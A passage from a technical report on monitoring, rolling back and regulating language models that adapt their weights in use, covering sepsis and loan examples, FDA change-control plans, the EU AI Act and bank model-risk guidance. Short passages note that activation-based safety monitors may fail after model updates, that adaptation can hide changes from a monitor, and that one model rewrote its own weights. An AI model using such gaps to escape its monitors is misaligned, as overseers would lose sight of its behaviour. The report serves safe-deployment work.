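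With a limit of 7% and a bet of 0.46, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.43 and each right one by 0.97. If the true error rate is 10%, the wealth reaches 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%, after about 490 reviewed answers, or five days at 100 answers a day. But if the error rate had first been 4% for ten days, the same bets would have reduced the wealth to below one ten-millionth before the rate rose. The operator has to make the bets smaller while errors are rare, or reset the wealth regularly.

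### Keeping the monitor separate from the learning

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested using the same feedback to update and monitor models that forecast series such as electricity use and traffic. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one unusual outcome could count against the model up to 96 times.

In simulations with nothing to detect, a monitor raised false alarms in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped. The same could happen in a hospital that counted one patient's recovery as the outcome of 20 separate answers. Scoring only forecasts whose outcomes did not overlap restored the guarantee on false alarms for a fixed scorer. For a learning model, it reduced false alarms but provided no guarantee. On real data, even a frozen model's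 errors set off the monitor in all 45 runs, so adaptation was not the only cause of alarms.

Adaptation can also hide a change from a monitor. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, a detector that monitored a frozen copy's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised none when it monitored the adapting model's errors. The adapting model had adjusted to the change as intended, but its operator would not have known that conditions had changed. A more basic problem was that the adapting model did worse than the frozen copy in 29 of 30 comparisons when feedback arrived as late as it would in practice.

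These results are a further reason to keep the monitoring sample, and the reviewers' corrections to it, out of the training data.

### Other signals and the samples they need

Running a frozen copy of the model on the same queries roughly doubles the computation needed to answer them, not counting the updates, but it lets reviewers concentrate on the queries where the two models disagree. Suppose only the frozen copy is right on 8% of queries and only the adapting model is right on 2%. About 180 queries would then include 18 where exactly one model is right. If the two models were equally accurate, the frozen copy would be right on at least 13 of those 18 only about 5% of the time. With the 8% and 2% rates, that would happen 87% of the time.

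The operator can run **fixed test questions** every day on a temporary copy of the model with updates switched off. The answers are already known, so this requires no new human labels. If the base model answered every question correctly and the adapted model now fails 1% of questions of that kind, a set of 299 questions has a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

**Human review** of random answers is the only one of these signals that directly measures the current error rate. Reviewing 100 answers a day at three minutes each takes five hours. A random sample of this size barely covers small groups, so the operator should review extra answers from them.

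The operator can measure the **distance from the base weights** without querying the model. For a LoRA adapter, which stores its change as two small matrices, the operator should measure the change in their product, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. The operator could set the limit at the largest distance seen in 59 test streams, which would give a new stream of the same kind a 1 in 60 chance of exceeding it. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but the model may be unsafe even when the distance is small.

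| Signal | Sample for the illustrative service | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | About 180 queries | Whether adaptation is helping | Errors that both models make |
| Fixed questions | 299 a day | Lost skills and refusals | Problems with new kinds of query |
| Human review | 100 random answers a day | The current error rate | Rare errors and small groups |
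| Distance from base weights | 59 streams before release, then none | Unusually large changes | Small but harmful changes |

Some safety monitors read a model's activations, the internal values it computes while answering. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that such a monitor usually stays fixed after training on the base model, even when the deployed model changes. An operator who relies on such a monitor should also test it on the adapted weights.

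### Who may stop the model, and what replaces it

Stopping the updates and replacing the weights are separate actions. If the operator only stops the updates, the model keeps answering with weights that may already be damaged. The table shows one way a hospital might divide the authority for these actions.

| Action | Who may take it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop updates | Any trained user, or an automatic alarm | The current weights keep answering |
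| Return to the base weights | The person on duty, or an automatic alarm for serious errors | Tested weights answer, without anything learned since release |
| Withdraw the model | The head of the service | Staff work without it |
| Restart updates | A reviewer who did not design the update rule | The model learns again under closer monitoring |

Stopping updates should be easy because it does little harm. The model misses some new learning, and the operator can resume from the same weights if the alarm was false. Restarting them should require more evidence than stopping them, and a different person should make the decision.

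The base weights are the natural fallback because evaluators have tested them, but they may be out of date. Running a frozen copy in parallel with the adapting model measures their current error rate. If that rate is also unacceptable, the hospital needs an earlier adapted version that passes its tests, or a way of working without the model.

Automatic resets can also do harm. Lim and colleagues found that when a method fully reset an image classifier on a fixed schedule, performance dropped sharply after each reset. They propose resetting only when collapse seems likely, and only the layers nearest the output. This may preserve more accuracy, but it produces a mixture of base and adapted weights that no evaluator has tested.

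In Han and colleagues' system, an alarm reset the model's estimate of its own certainty so that it would learn faster from the next outcomes. When those outcomes were corrupted, it learned the wrong thing faster. With immediate feedback, the model's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs under the full alarm response, but in only one of 450 without the reset. With delayed feedback, removing the reset made almost no difference to the number of such failures. A company should test its automatic response to alarms, along with the update rule, before release.

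### How far to roll back

The alarm may come well after the damage began, so the operator should return to weights from before the damage. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate when a change began by finding the point where their forward and backward confidence sequences are furthest apart. They have no proof that this estimate is accurate, but it was accurate in their simulations.

Weights saved just before a visible rise in errors may already be damaged, because damage can be almost invisible at first, as it was in Luo and colleagues' self-training experiments. If the operator knows which input caused the harm, the safe choice is to restore a copy saved before that input. Otherwise, the operator can test the nightly checkpoints on fixed questions and recent reviewed cases. The operator can search 30 nights in five rounds by testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the remaining range,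 provided that the damage persists once it appears. If no checkpoint is clearly sound, the base weights are safer.

When a model stores its learned changes separately from its base weights, discarding those changes restores the original weights bit for bit, as *In-Cell Learning* describes. Removing one harmful update from the middle of a sequence requires repeating the later updates without it, as for an erasure request. The resulting weights need the same tests as a gated update.

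A model might also repair itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model found a corrupted part in a copy of itself and fixed it without training. The repaired copy recovered to 83% of the base model's accuracy on images. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters damaged themselves when they tried to edit their weights, so an operator with a stored copy has little reason to risk self-repair.

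### Reviewing the decisions already made

Rollback restores a model's earlier weights but does not undo the decisions people or systems have already made using its output. By then, a patient may have taken the wrong dose, a bank may have refused a loan, or a container may be on a ship. The model's wrong answers may also remain in patient notes, customer files and open conversations, where staff or the restored model could use them again.

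The review should therefore cover every answer the model gave from the time its weights were last known to be sound until the operator replaced the damaged ones. If the illustrative service returned to its base weights three days after its error rate rose to 10%, it would have 30,000 answers to review, about 3,000 of them wrong. If it took ten days, it would have 100,000 answers to review, about 10,000 of them wrong.

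Reviewers cannot read all 30,000 answers from the three-day failure, but the operator can rerun the stored queries on the restored weights and compare the answers. If 8% differed in a way that mattered, reviewers would have 2,400 cases to check. They should start with decisions that could still cause serious harm and can still be corrected, such as a repeat prescription that a patient is still taking.

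Two models can also make the same mistake, so reviewers need a random sample of the other 27,600 answers. If they checked 299 and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were seriously wrong. That could still mean up to 276 serious errors, so the hospital might need a larger sample for high-risk decisions.

When reviewers find an error, the hospital has to tell the people affected and correct both the decision and the record. It should also keep the answers from the bad period out of future training data until someone has checked them.

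### When updates may start again

If the investigation shows that the alarm was false, updates can resume from the weights at which they stopped. Otherwise, the operator should find the cause and reproduce the failure from the log before resuming updates. If the operator changes the update rule, the new tests should include the stream that caused the failure.

The repaired system can then adapt in the background while the frozen model answers users. This trial should last longer than the original failure took to appear, even if early results are good. If the true error rate is 4%, reviewers would need to check about 400 answers to have a good chance of showing that it is below the 7% limit. At 100 answers a day, that takes four days, but if the original failure took three weeks to develop, the trial should last more than three weeks.

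*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends releasing changes to low-risk uses first and checking the alarm thresholds there before expanding. A hospital could start with appointment letters and leave medication questions to the frozen model. If the cause of an alarm remains unknown, the hospital can keep the model frozen and use the reviewed corrections in an update that must pass checks before release.

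## Getting changes approved in healthcare

A vendor that has tested an update may still need a regulator's permission before a hospital can use it on patients. The regulator will want evidence that the new version is safe and a clear account of what changed. Both are harder to supply for a model that adapts in use.

### Results on medical questions

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared a frozen Llama 3.1 8B with two adapted versions on multiple-choice medical questions. One version learned from its own majority answers, as in TTRL. The other used their method, PROSE, in which a second 8-billion-parameter model judges each step of a solution. The reward is the lowest score that any step receives:

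r = min_i p_i

where p_i is the judge's probability that step i is correct. A solution without a readable final answer earns nothing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers to each question.

| Question set | Frozen | Majority vote | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 63.6 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
| MedQA, four options | 65.4 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
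| DDXPlus | 69.5 | 76.1 | 85.8 |
| Average | 63.5 | 67.1 | 74.0 |

With PROSE, the general-purpose Llama model did better than every specialised medical model of similar size in the comparison, the best of which averaged 66.5%. Majority-vote training helped much less than it appears to in the table. It raised the accuracy of single answers a little but did not improve the result of a vote among 16 answers, so a hospital that already took a majority vote among a frozen model's answers would have gained nothing from it.

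Fan and colleagues traced the problem to the short list of options. They trained a model on the same mathematics problems in two formats. Accuracy rose steadily when the model wrote its own answers, but rose and then collapsed when it chose from four options. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, most wrong answers differed from one another and so earned no reward. With four options, different mistakes often lead to the same letter, which then wins the vote. Many clinical tasks, such as assigning a triage category, also have few possible answers, so majority-vote training looks like a poor choice for them.

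PROSE is also sensitive to how step scores are combined. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the average step score instead of the lowest, the reward rose while accuracy fell, because many easy steps can hide a bad one. A rising reward therefore doesn't show that medical accuracy is improving.

The experiments resemble a gated update more than adaptation during a consultation. The model trained on the test questions, without their answers, for ten rounds with 32 attempts at each question per round. Only training requires the judge, so a vendor could freeze the trained model and test it before release. Fan and colleagues report that the gains carried over to question sets the model had not trained on. But these are benchmark questions with listed right answers, and the scores do not measure whether patients would receive better treatment.

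Other medical studies adapt models that do not work mainly with text. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) uses intensive-care records to predict, 24 hours ahead, which patients will need a ventilator. It reports better predictions at outside hospitals than other test-time training methods achieve, but warns that the method may be sensitive to extreme changes in clinical practice. *CoTBox-TTT* (2025) adapts models that answer questions about medical images and also reports more reliable results. Neither result is strong evidence about a language model that reads notes.

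### When a language model is a medical device

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes the legal definition, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. A language model that drafts appointment letters would normally fall outside this definition, but the same model with the same weights would probably meet it if the vendor sold it to recommend doses.

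Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative software and certain tools whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. A vendor should find out early whether its product is excluded, because an excluded product doesn't need the FDA's permission.

Once a device is on the market, its maker generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA proposed a different arrangement for AI in 2019. The maker would describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the FDA would review the plan along with the device.

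### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Regulators often call a frozen model "locked" and a model that changes in use "adaptive". In December 2024 the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

The FDA uses "continuous learning" for changes that software makes automatically and "manual" for changes that involve a human step. A system that retrained itself overnight, tested the result and installed it without human help would count as continuous learning, even though each version would be a frozen model. A system that changed its weights after each note without any testing would also count. The two systems need very different evidence, and the FDA can't tell which kind a device is if the vendor says only that it "learns continuously".

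The FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper with an action plan in 2021. In December 2022, Congress gave change plans a legal basis in Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a maker carry out changes without a new submission if they follow an authorised plan. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024.

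The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts, and a vendor preparing a plan should work from it. The recommendations are not legally binding, and the plans are voluntary. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the 2024 text, officials stressed that makers may still file a separate submission for each change.

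### The three parts of a change plan

The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists the changes the maker plans and the performance it expects from each. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how narrow this permission is. A maker retrains patient-monitoring software under a plan to reduce false alarms. The new version can predict that a patient will become unstable, while the old one could only detect instability as it began. The maker cannot advertise this ability without another submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. An adapting language model could also acquire abilities that nobody planned, and these might affect its output before its maker noticed.

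The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will produce, test and release each change. It has four components:

- *Data management* covers how the maker collects data, determines the right answers and keeps test cases away from training. The FDA also asks what prevents someone from adding malicious data or training the model too heavily on repeated data.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the change, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
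- *Performance evaluation* covers the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks, which the maker sets in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against small losses adding up.
- *Update procedures* cover how the maker installs the change, informs users and monitors the device afterwards. The FDA asks whether there will be a plan for returning to an earlier version.

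If a new version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record it and must not release the version.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including bias. The maker compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change, then explains how the tests control the risks, how one change affects another, and what all the changes do together.

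A maker has to follow the plan exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has permission to improve the software's performance at particular sites for patients with a certain condition. The maker may release the retrained model at those sites if it follows the protocol. If it has to use a different method from the plan's to determine the right answers, it will need a new submission, even though the plan included the change itself. Departing from a plan can make the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale or order its seizure.

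### Automatic updates, local versions and labels

The FDA says it will consider automatic updates, taking into account the benefits and risks of the particular device and the agency's own experience with such plans. It suggests that makers define boundaries for what the software may change and discuss the proposal with the agency before applying. The update frequencies it mentions range from once a year or less to continuous change during use.

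This invites vendors to make a case but does not give them permission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that the 2025 version gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of models. The FDA's other recent work also points towards closer supervision. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft guidance from 2025 discusses plans for detecting data drift after a device goes into use. An FDA rule in force since February 2026 requires makers of medical devices to follow an international standard for quality management.

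A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals. The maker must say which changes will be local and which site conditions justify them. This suits a model with a separate adapter for each hospital, but each adapter then needs its own evidence and entry in the records.

The label has to state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the maker releases updates, it should describe what changed, how the current version performs, and what data it used. The label should also cover changes specific to the user's site. It must not describe a change that the user's version does not yet contain. Devices that carry a unique device identifier need a new identifier for each new version or model.

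The plan has a title and a version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, it has to summarise the changes already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review those changes again, but it needs to know how the current device performs.

### How makers have used the plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the contents of those plans:

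| What the plan reported | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Way of notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that described how users would learn about changes, 70% relied on labels or instructions, 33% on notices in the software, 30% on direct messages and 18% on release notes. Just over half used more than one method. A doctor is unlikely to reread the instructions before each shift, so a change that affects how she should interpret an answer also needs an on-screen notice.

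Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may have planned no significant changes. The figures also do not separate automatic updates from manual ones, so they do not show how willing the FDA has been to authorise automatic updates.

Fibresolve is locked software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a gated update in which the manufacturer retrained the software under a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the manufacturer had to confirm before release that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

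### Drafting a plan for a model that learns each hospital's notes

Suppose a vendor sells a language model that reads emergency-department notes and flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor wants to give each hospital its own adapter, with good reason. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) points out that clinical practice, coding systems, note templates and patients all differ between sites and change over time.

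*FlatASCEND* (2026) gives an idea of how much sites can differ. It describes a small model that predicts sequences of clinical events, such as laboratory tests and diagnoses. On records from 208 hospitals outside its training data, the model had a perplexity of 776. About 30 minutes of ordinary fine-tuning on one GPU reduced this to 27.4. The model does not process clinical notes, and lower perplexity does not guarantee better diagnoses. But the result suggests that a hospital can gain a great deal from one round of local training, even if the model does not change afterwards.

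The table shows the core of an invented plan for local gated updates. The last column shows how each clause would apply to a model that updates its adapter after every note.

| Clause | Draft for local gated updates | With continual adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain one hospital's adapter to reduce false alarms; base weights, intended use and patient group stay the same | Can limit which weights change, but cannot specify the resulting performance |
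| Frequency | At most twice a year, once enough confirmed cases are available | Cannot wait for confirmed cases |
| Right answers | Two doctors review each record without seeing the model's flag | Possible only if updates wait for the doctors |
| Test cases | Later patients from the same hospital, plus a fixed set from other hospitals; none used for training | Can meet, if the software never trains on these patients |
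| Pass mark | Sensitivity above 80% with 95% confidence, and fewer false alarms than the original and current versions on the same cases | Cannot test each new set of weights before use |
| Failed test | Record the failure and keep the current version | Cannot meet, because the failed weights are already in use |
| Label | Version, date and test results for this hospital | Cannot keep up with weights that change all day |
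| Monitoring | Review a sample every month and return to the last tested version if necessary | Can meet, with more frequent checks |
| Impact assessment | Effects of each hospital's update and of successive updates | Can cover only the streams the vendor has tested |

The pass mark largely determines how often the vendor can update the model. Suppose the original model detects 85% of sepsis cases and the new version is equally good. To have an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 80%, the vendor needs

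n = (1.645·√(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842·√(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05² ≈ 370

confirmed cases of sepsis. The number 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. A hospital that confirms three cases a day would take about four months to collect them. In six months it would have about 550 cases, which leaves about 180 for training. A small hospital with one case a week would need seven years for the test alone, so it would have to share an adapter with similar hospitals.

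Faster computers would not shorten this wait. At 500 notes a day, a continually adapting model in the larger hospital would change about 60,000 times before the wait ended.

The clause on test cases also needs the FDA's agreement. The agency generally wants test data from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. That makes sense for a model meant for every hospital, but a local adapter only has to work at one. The draft therefore calls for testing the adapter on later patients from that hospital and using cases from elsewhere to check for lost abilities. The vendor should first remove duplicated notes and overlapping patients, which would inflate the results.

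The vendor could ask the FDA to authorise the update rule itself, and offer tests on many streams of notes as evidence. This is possible in principle, because the agency is willing to consider automatic changes. The vendor could limit the size of each update and have software check each one on a few trusted cases. But a check on 20 sepsis cases could easily miss a serious loss of sensitivity, and a small weight change does not guarantee a small change in the answers. The vendor would be asking the FDA to accept a prediction about future versions instead of a test of each one.

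With per-query adaptation, a vendor has a better argument that it has not modified the device on the market, because it can test the adaptation before release as one fixed function. The FDA might disagree, since the weights do change during use, so the vendor should ask the FDA before relying on this argument.

A vendor that still wants continual learning can confine it to a background copy that trains only on data the plan allows. Twice a year, the vendor would freeze the copy, test it and release it if it passed. Every clause in the draft would then apply to a fixed set of weights.

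### European and British rules

In the European Union, a medical language model can fall under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act classes the model as high-risk if device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. The provider, usually the company that develops the model, must show that the model meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

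Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance are exempt if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A provider that can describe only its update rule, and not the resulting performance, would have difficulty using this exemption.

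The exception resembles an American change plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed the description must be. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in device law, where notified bodies and the maker's quality system govern most changes. A vendor could therefore plan a change properly under the AI Act and still need its notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

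Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The false penicillin allergies that spread from a model's drafts into its training data would be an example of such a feedback loop.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a medical dispute, and the logs may not contain enough to replay an update. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. A hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's system can take on the provider's duties, so it should leave learning switched off unless the vendor's documentation covers it.

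An amending law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical device law already applies.

The British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published principles for change plans in 2023 with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, the maker should define changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles are not themselves a route to approval, so authorisation of a plan in the United States does not determine whether a British hospital may use the updated device.

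The same rules on substantial modification and feedback loops apply to some systems in finance and logistics. The AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also lists systems that allocate work according to individual behaviour, which could include one that assigns deliveries to drivers based on their past conduct. Ordinary route planning would usually not be covered. For credit scoring and work allocation, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no notified body will check whether its description of future changes is specific enough.

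## Meeting supervisors' expectations in finance

A bank can usually put a new model into service on its own authority, whereas a medical device needs a regulator's permission before its maker can sell it. Models that calculate regulatory capital are an exception, because a bank needs its supervisor's approval to use them. For other models, the bank's staff validate the model, and supervisors later examine how well they did it. A bank that wants a model to adapt in use must therefore convince its own validators, and later an examiner who may arrive after the weights have changed many times.

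### What adaptation has achieved on financial tasks

There is little evidence that changing weights in use helps with financial work. TLM, which trains on the wording of questions, lost most of its gain on finance questions when it ran online. Its scores measure shared wording, so they are weak evidence of how well it would handle lending or fraud.

The best figures on fraud detection in the studies discussed so far come from the conventional detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* Even the largest gain from retraining that detector would recover less than a third of the fall in its F1 score. The detector was retrained in the ordinary way, on known frauds, so the result supports gated updates more than adaptation in use. The strongest results on banking tasks came from language models with frozen weights, which learned from notes or well-chosen examples in the prompt.

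The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that fraud tools have to adapt as threats change, and that this makes them harder to validate before deployment. Its account of the problem is reasonable, but it reports no measured gains from adaptation. A more useful study would compare continual adaptation with daily gated updates on the same live transactions, with fraud confirmations arriving as late as they do in practice.

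### Model risk management and the guidance of April 2026

Model risk management is banks' term for validating, monitoring and governing their models. From 2011 the main American guidance on it was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, which it wrote with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

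The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. Validators first examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. They then compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. For an adapting model, the review of conceptual soundness has to cover the update rule as well as the base weights. Comparing outputs with outcomes is difficult in lending because outcomes arrive late.

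The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Such experts cannot challenge thousands of separate updates, but they can challenge the update rule and its limits.

In the one sentence that bears directly on adaptation, the agencies say that the timing, nature and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. They give no numbers, so each bank has to decide how much change calls for new validation. They also say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, although an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner, with limits or closer monitoring. Under continual adaptation, a bank would be relying on that exception for nearly every answer, because nearly every answer comes from weights that are in use for the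 first time.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to apply to smaller banks only if they use unusually many models or their models are unusually complex or risky.

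The guidance also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion among the main changes from the 2011 guidance, along with a narrower definition of a model. A conventional fraud classifier that retrains itself is therefore in scope, while a language model that drafts credit decisions is not. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a language model that returns only a fraud score. The bank would lose little by validating such a model as if the guidance applied, since it produces the same kind of estimate as the classifier.

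The change also removed some older advice on models that keep learning. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's handbook booklet containing that advice. According to IBM's *モデル・リスク管理に対するOCCの期待の進化*, a Japanese-language article on the booklet, the OCC had wanted banks to document how such models recalibrate, including the bounds within which a change counted as routine and needed no validation. A bank can still set such bounds. The OCC says the three agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

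### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The bulletin covers ordinary AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order.

The framework is a guide for the OCC's examiners. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, no matter how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

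Several of the 16 components in the supervisory framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) are relevant to models that change. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model-risk work to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on "continuously updated models". According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when updates change its behaviour. This is close to the problem of testing a model that changes its weights in use, but the OCC's wording also covers a vendor installing a new version whose weights stay fixed.

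According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests choosing monitoring measures and alarm thresholds to suit the rate of change, and checking for rare, serious failures as well as tracking average performance. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to test for drift and for changes in underlying models throughout a system's life. It also advises them to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including records of inputs, human overrides and changes to the system. For a model that adapts, this evidence would have to identify the weights that produced each answer.

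The OCC also suggests that a bank may describe a system's purpose in terms it can test, both before deployment and after a material change. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that an examiner may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank approves a model to sort card disputes, and after months of updates the model begins to tell customers whether they will win. An examiner may treat this as a control failure even if the predictions are accurate.

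An example method in the framework sorts uses into four risk tiers. Steptoe lists the method's seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether people can explain its outputs, and where the system came from. These factors do not include whether the weights change in use, so a frozen credit model and an adapting one could land in the same tier. The bank would then treat them differently only in how often it tests and monitors them.

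The framework does not bind banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that most of the framework's language is permissive, describing what a bank "may" or "could" do. A bank therefore cannot cite the framework as permission for continual adaptation, but it can use it to prepare for an examiner's questions. State-chartered banks may face different questions, since state supervisors published their own framework for examining AI in September 2026.

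### Rules in other countries

British and Canadian supervisors have addressed self-updating models more directly. In the table, the PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and OSFI is Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions.

| Document | Status | Treatment of changing models |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, United States | Issued 17 April 2026; not enforceable | Validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes |
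| OCC framework, United States | Issued 4 November 2026; for examiners | Model-risk work may reflect the rate of change |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | In effect since 17 May 2024 | The PRA combines recalibration with its expectations on model changes |
| Guideline E-23, Canada | Published 11 September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Institutions set criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed |

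The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to British banks, building societies and some investment firms with approval to use internal models for their capital requirements. The accompanying policy statement, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), explains that the PRA merged its expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically with its clause on model changes. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) reports that the PRA also clarified what it expects of banks for such changes taken together.

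Canadian financial institutions asked their regulator, OSFI, how they could approve modifications to a model that is always changing. OSFI answered in its letter on *Guideline E-23* that they should set internal criteria for when such a model has materially changed. This approach is workable, but it leaves banks with the hardest choice, which is what to count as a material change. They have until May 2027 to decide, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*.

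Singapore is at an earlier stage. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025 and asked for comments.

A bank could satisfy both the British concern and the Canadian one by measuring change in decisions instead of weights. If d_A(x) is the decision that the model makes on application x with adapter A, the share of decisions that differ between adapters A and B is

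D(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[d_A(x_i) ≠ d_B(x_i)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree. The bank could call a change material when D between the current adapter and the last validated one exceeds 1%. Comparing with the last validated adapter, instead of yesterday's, keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed.

### The same applicant on different days

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on Monday and the bank refuses her. She applies again on Friday with the same income, debts and payment history, and the bank approves her. Lenders have always changed their criteria, so equal treatment must allow the answer to the same application to change over time. But someone at the bank normally decides on the change, knows the reason for it, and applies it to everyone from a certain date. If the bank uses a model that continually changes its weights, the woman's answer may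 change because of who else applied that week.

Per-query adaptation starts every application from the same base weights, so if the arithmetic is repeatable, two applicants with identical finances will usually get the same answer. They might still get different answers if one describes her job in unusual words and so causes a different update. The bank can test for this with pairs of files that differ only in wording.

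The bank can measure the effect of continual adaptation with a paired test. It runs 1,000 past applications that the model has never trained on, once with Monday's adapter, A, and once with Friday's, B. The software discards any update after each application, so every application starts from the stored adapter. In this invented example, 30 decisions differ between A and B, so D, the share of decisions that differ, is 3%.

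Before interpreting the 3%, the bank should run adapter A twice, because server load alone can change some answers. If two runs of the same adapter disagree on 25 applications, most of the 30 differences may not come from learning. The bank would still have an equal-treatment problem, but freezing the weights would not fix it.

If the two runs of A agree completely, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed decisions is about 2% to 4%. At 500 applications a day, roughly 10 to 21 people would get a different decision from the other adapter. The table shows who they are, and 200 of the applicants belong to one group that the law protects from discrimination.

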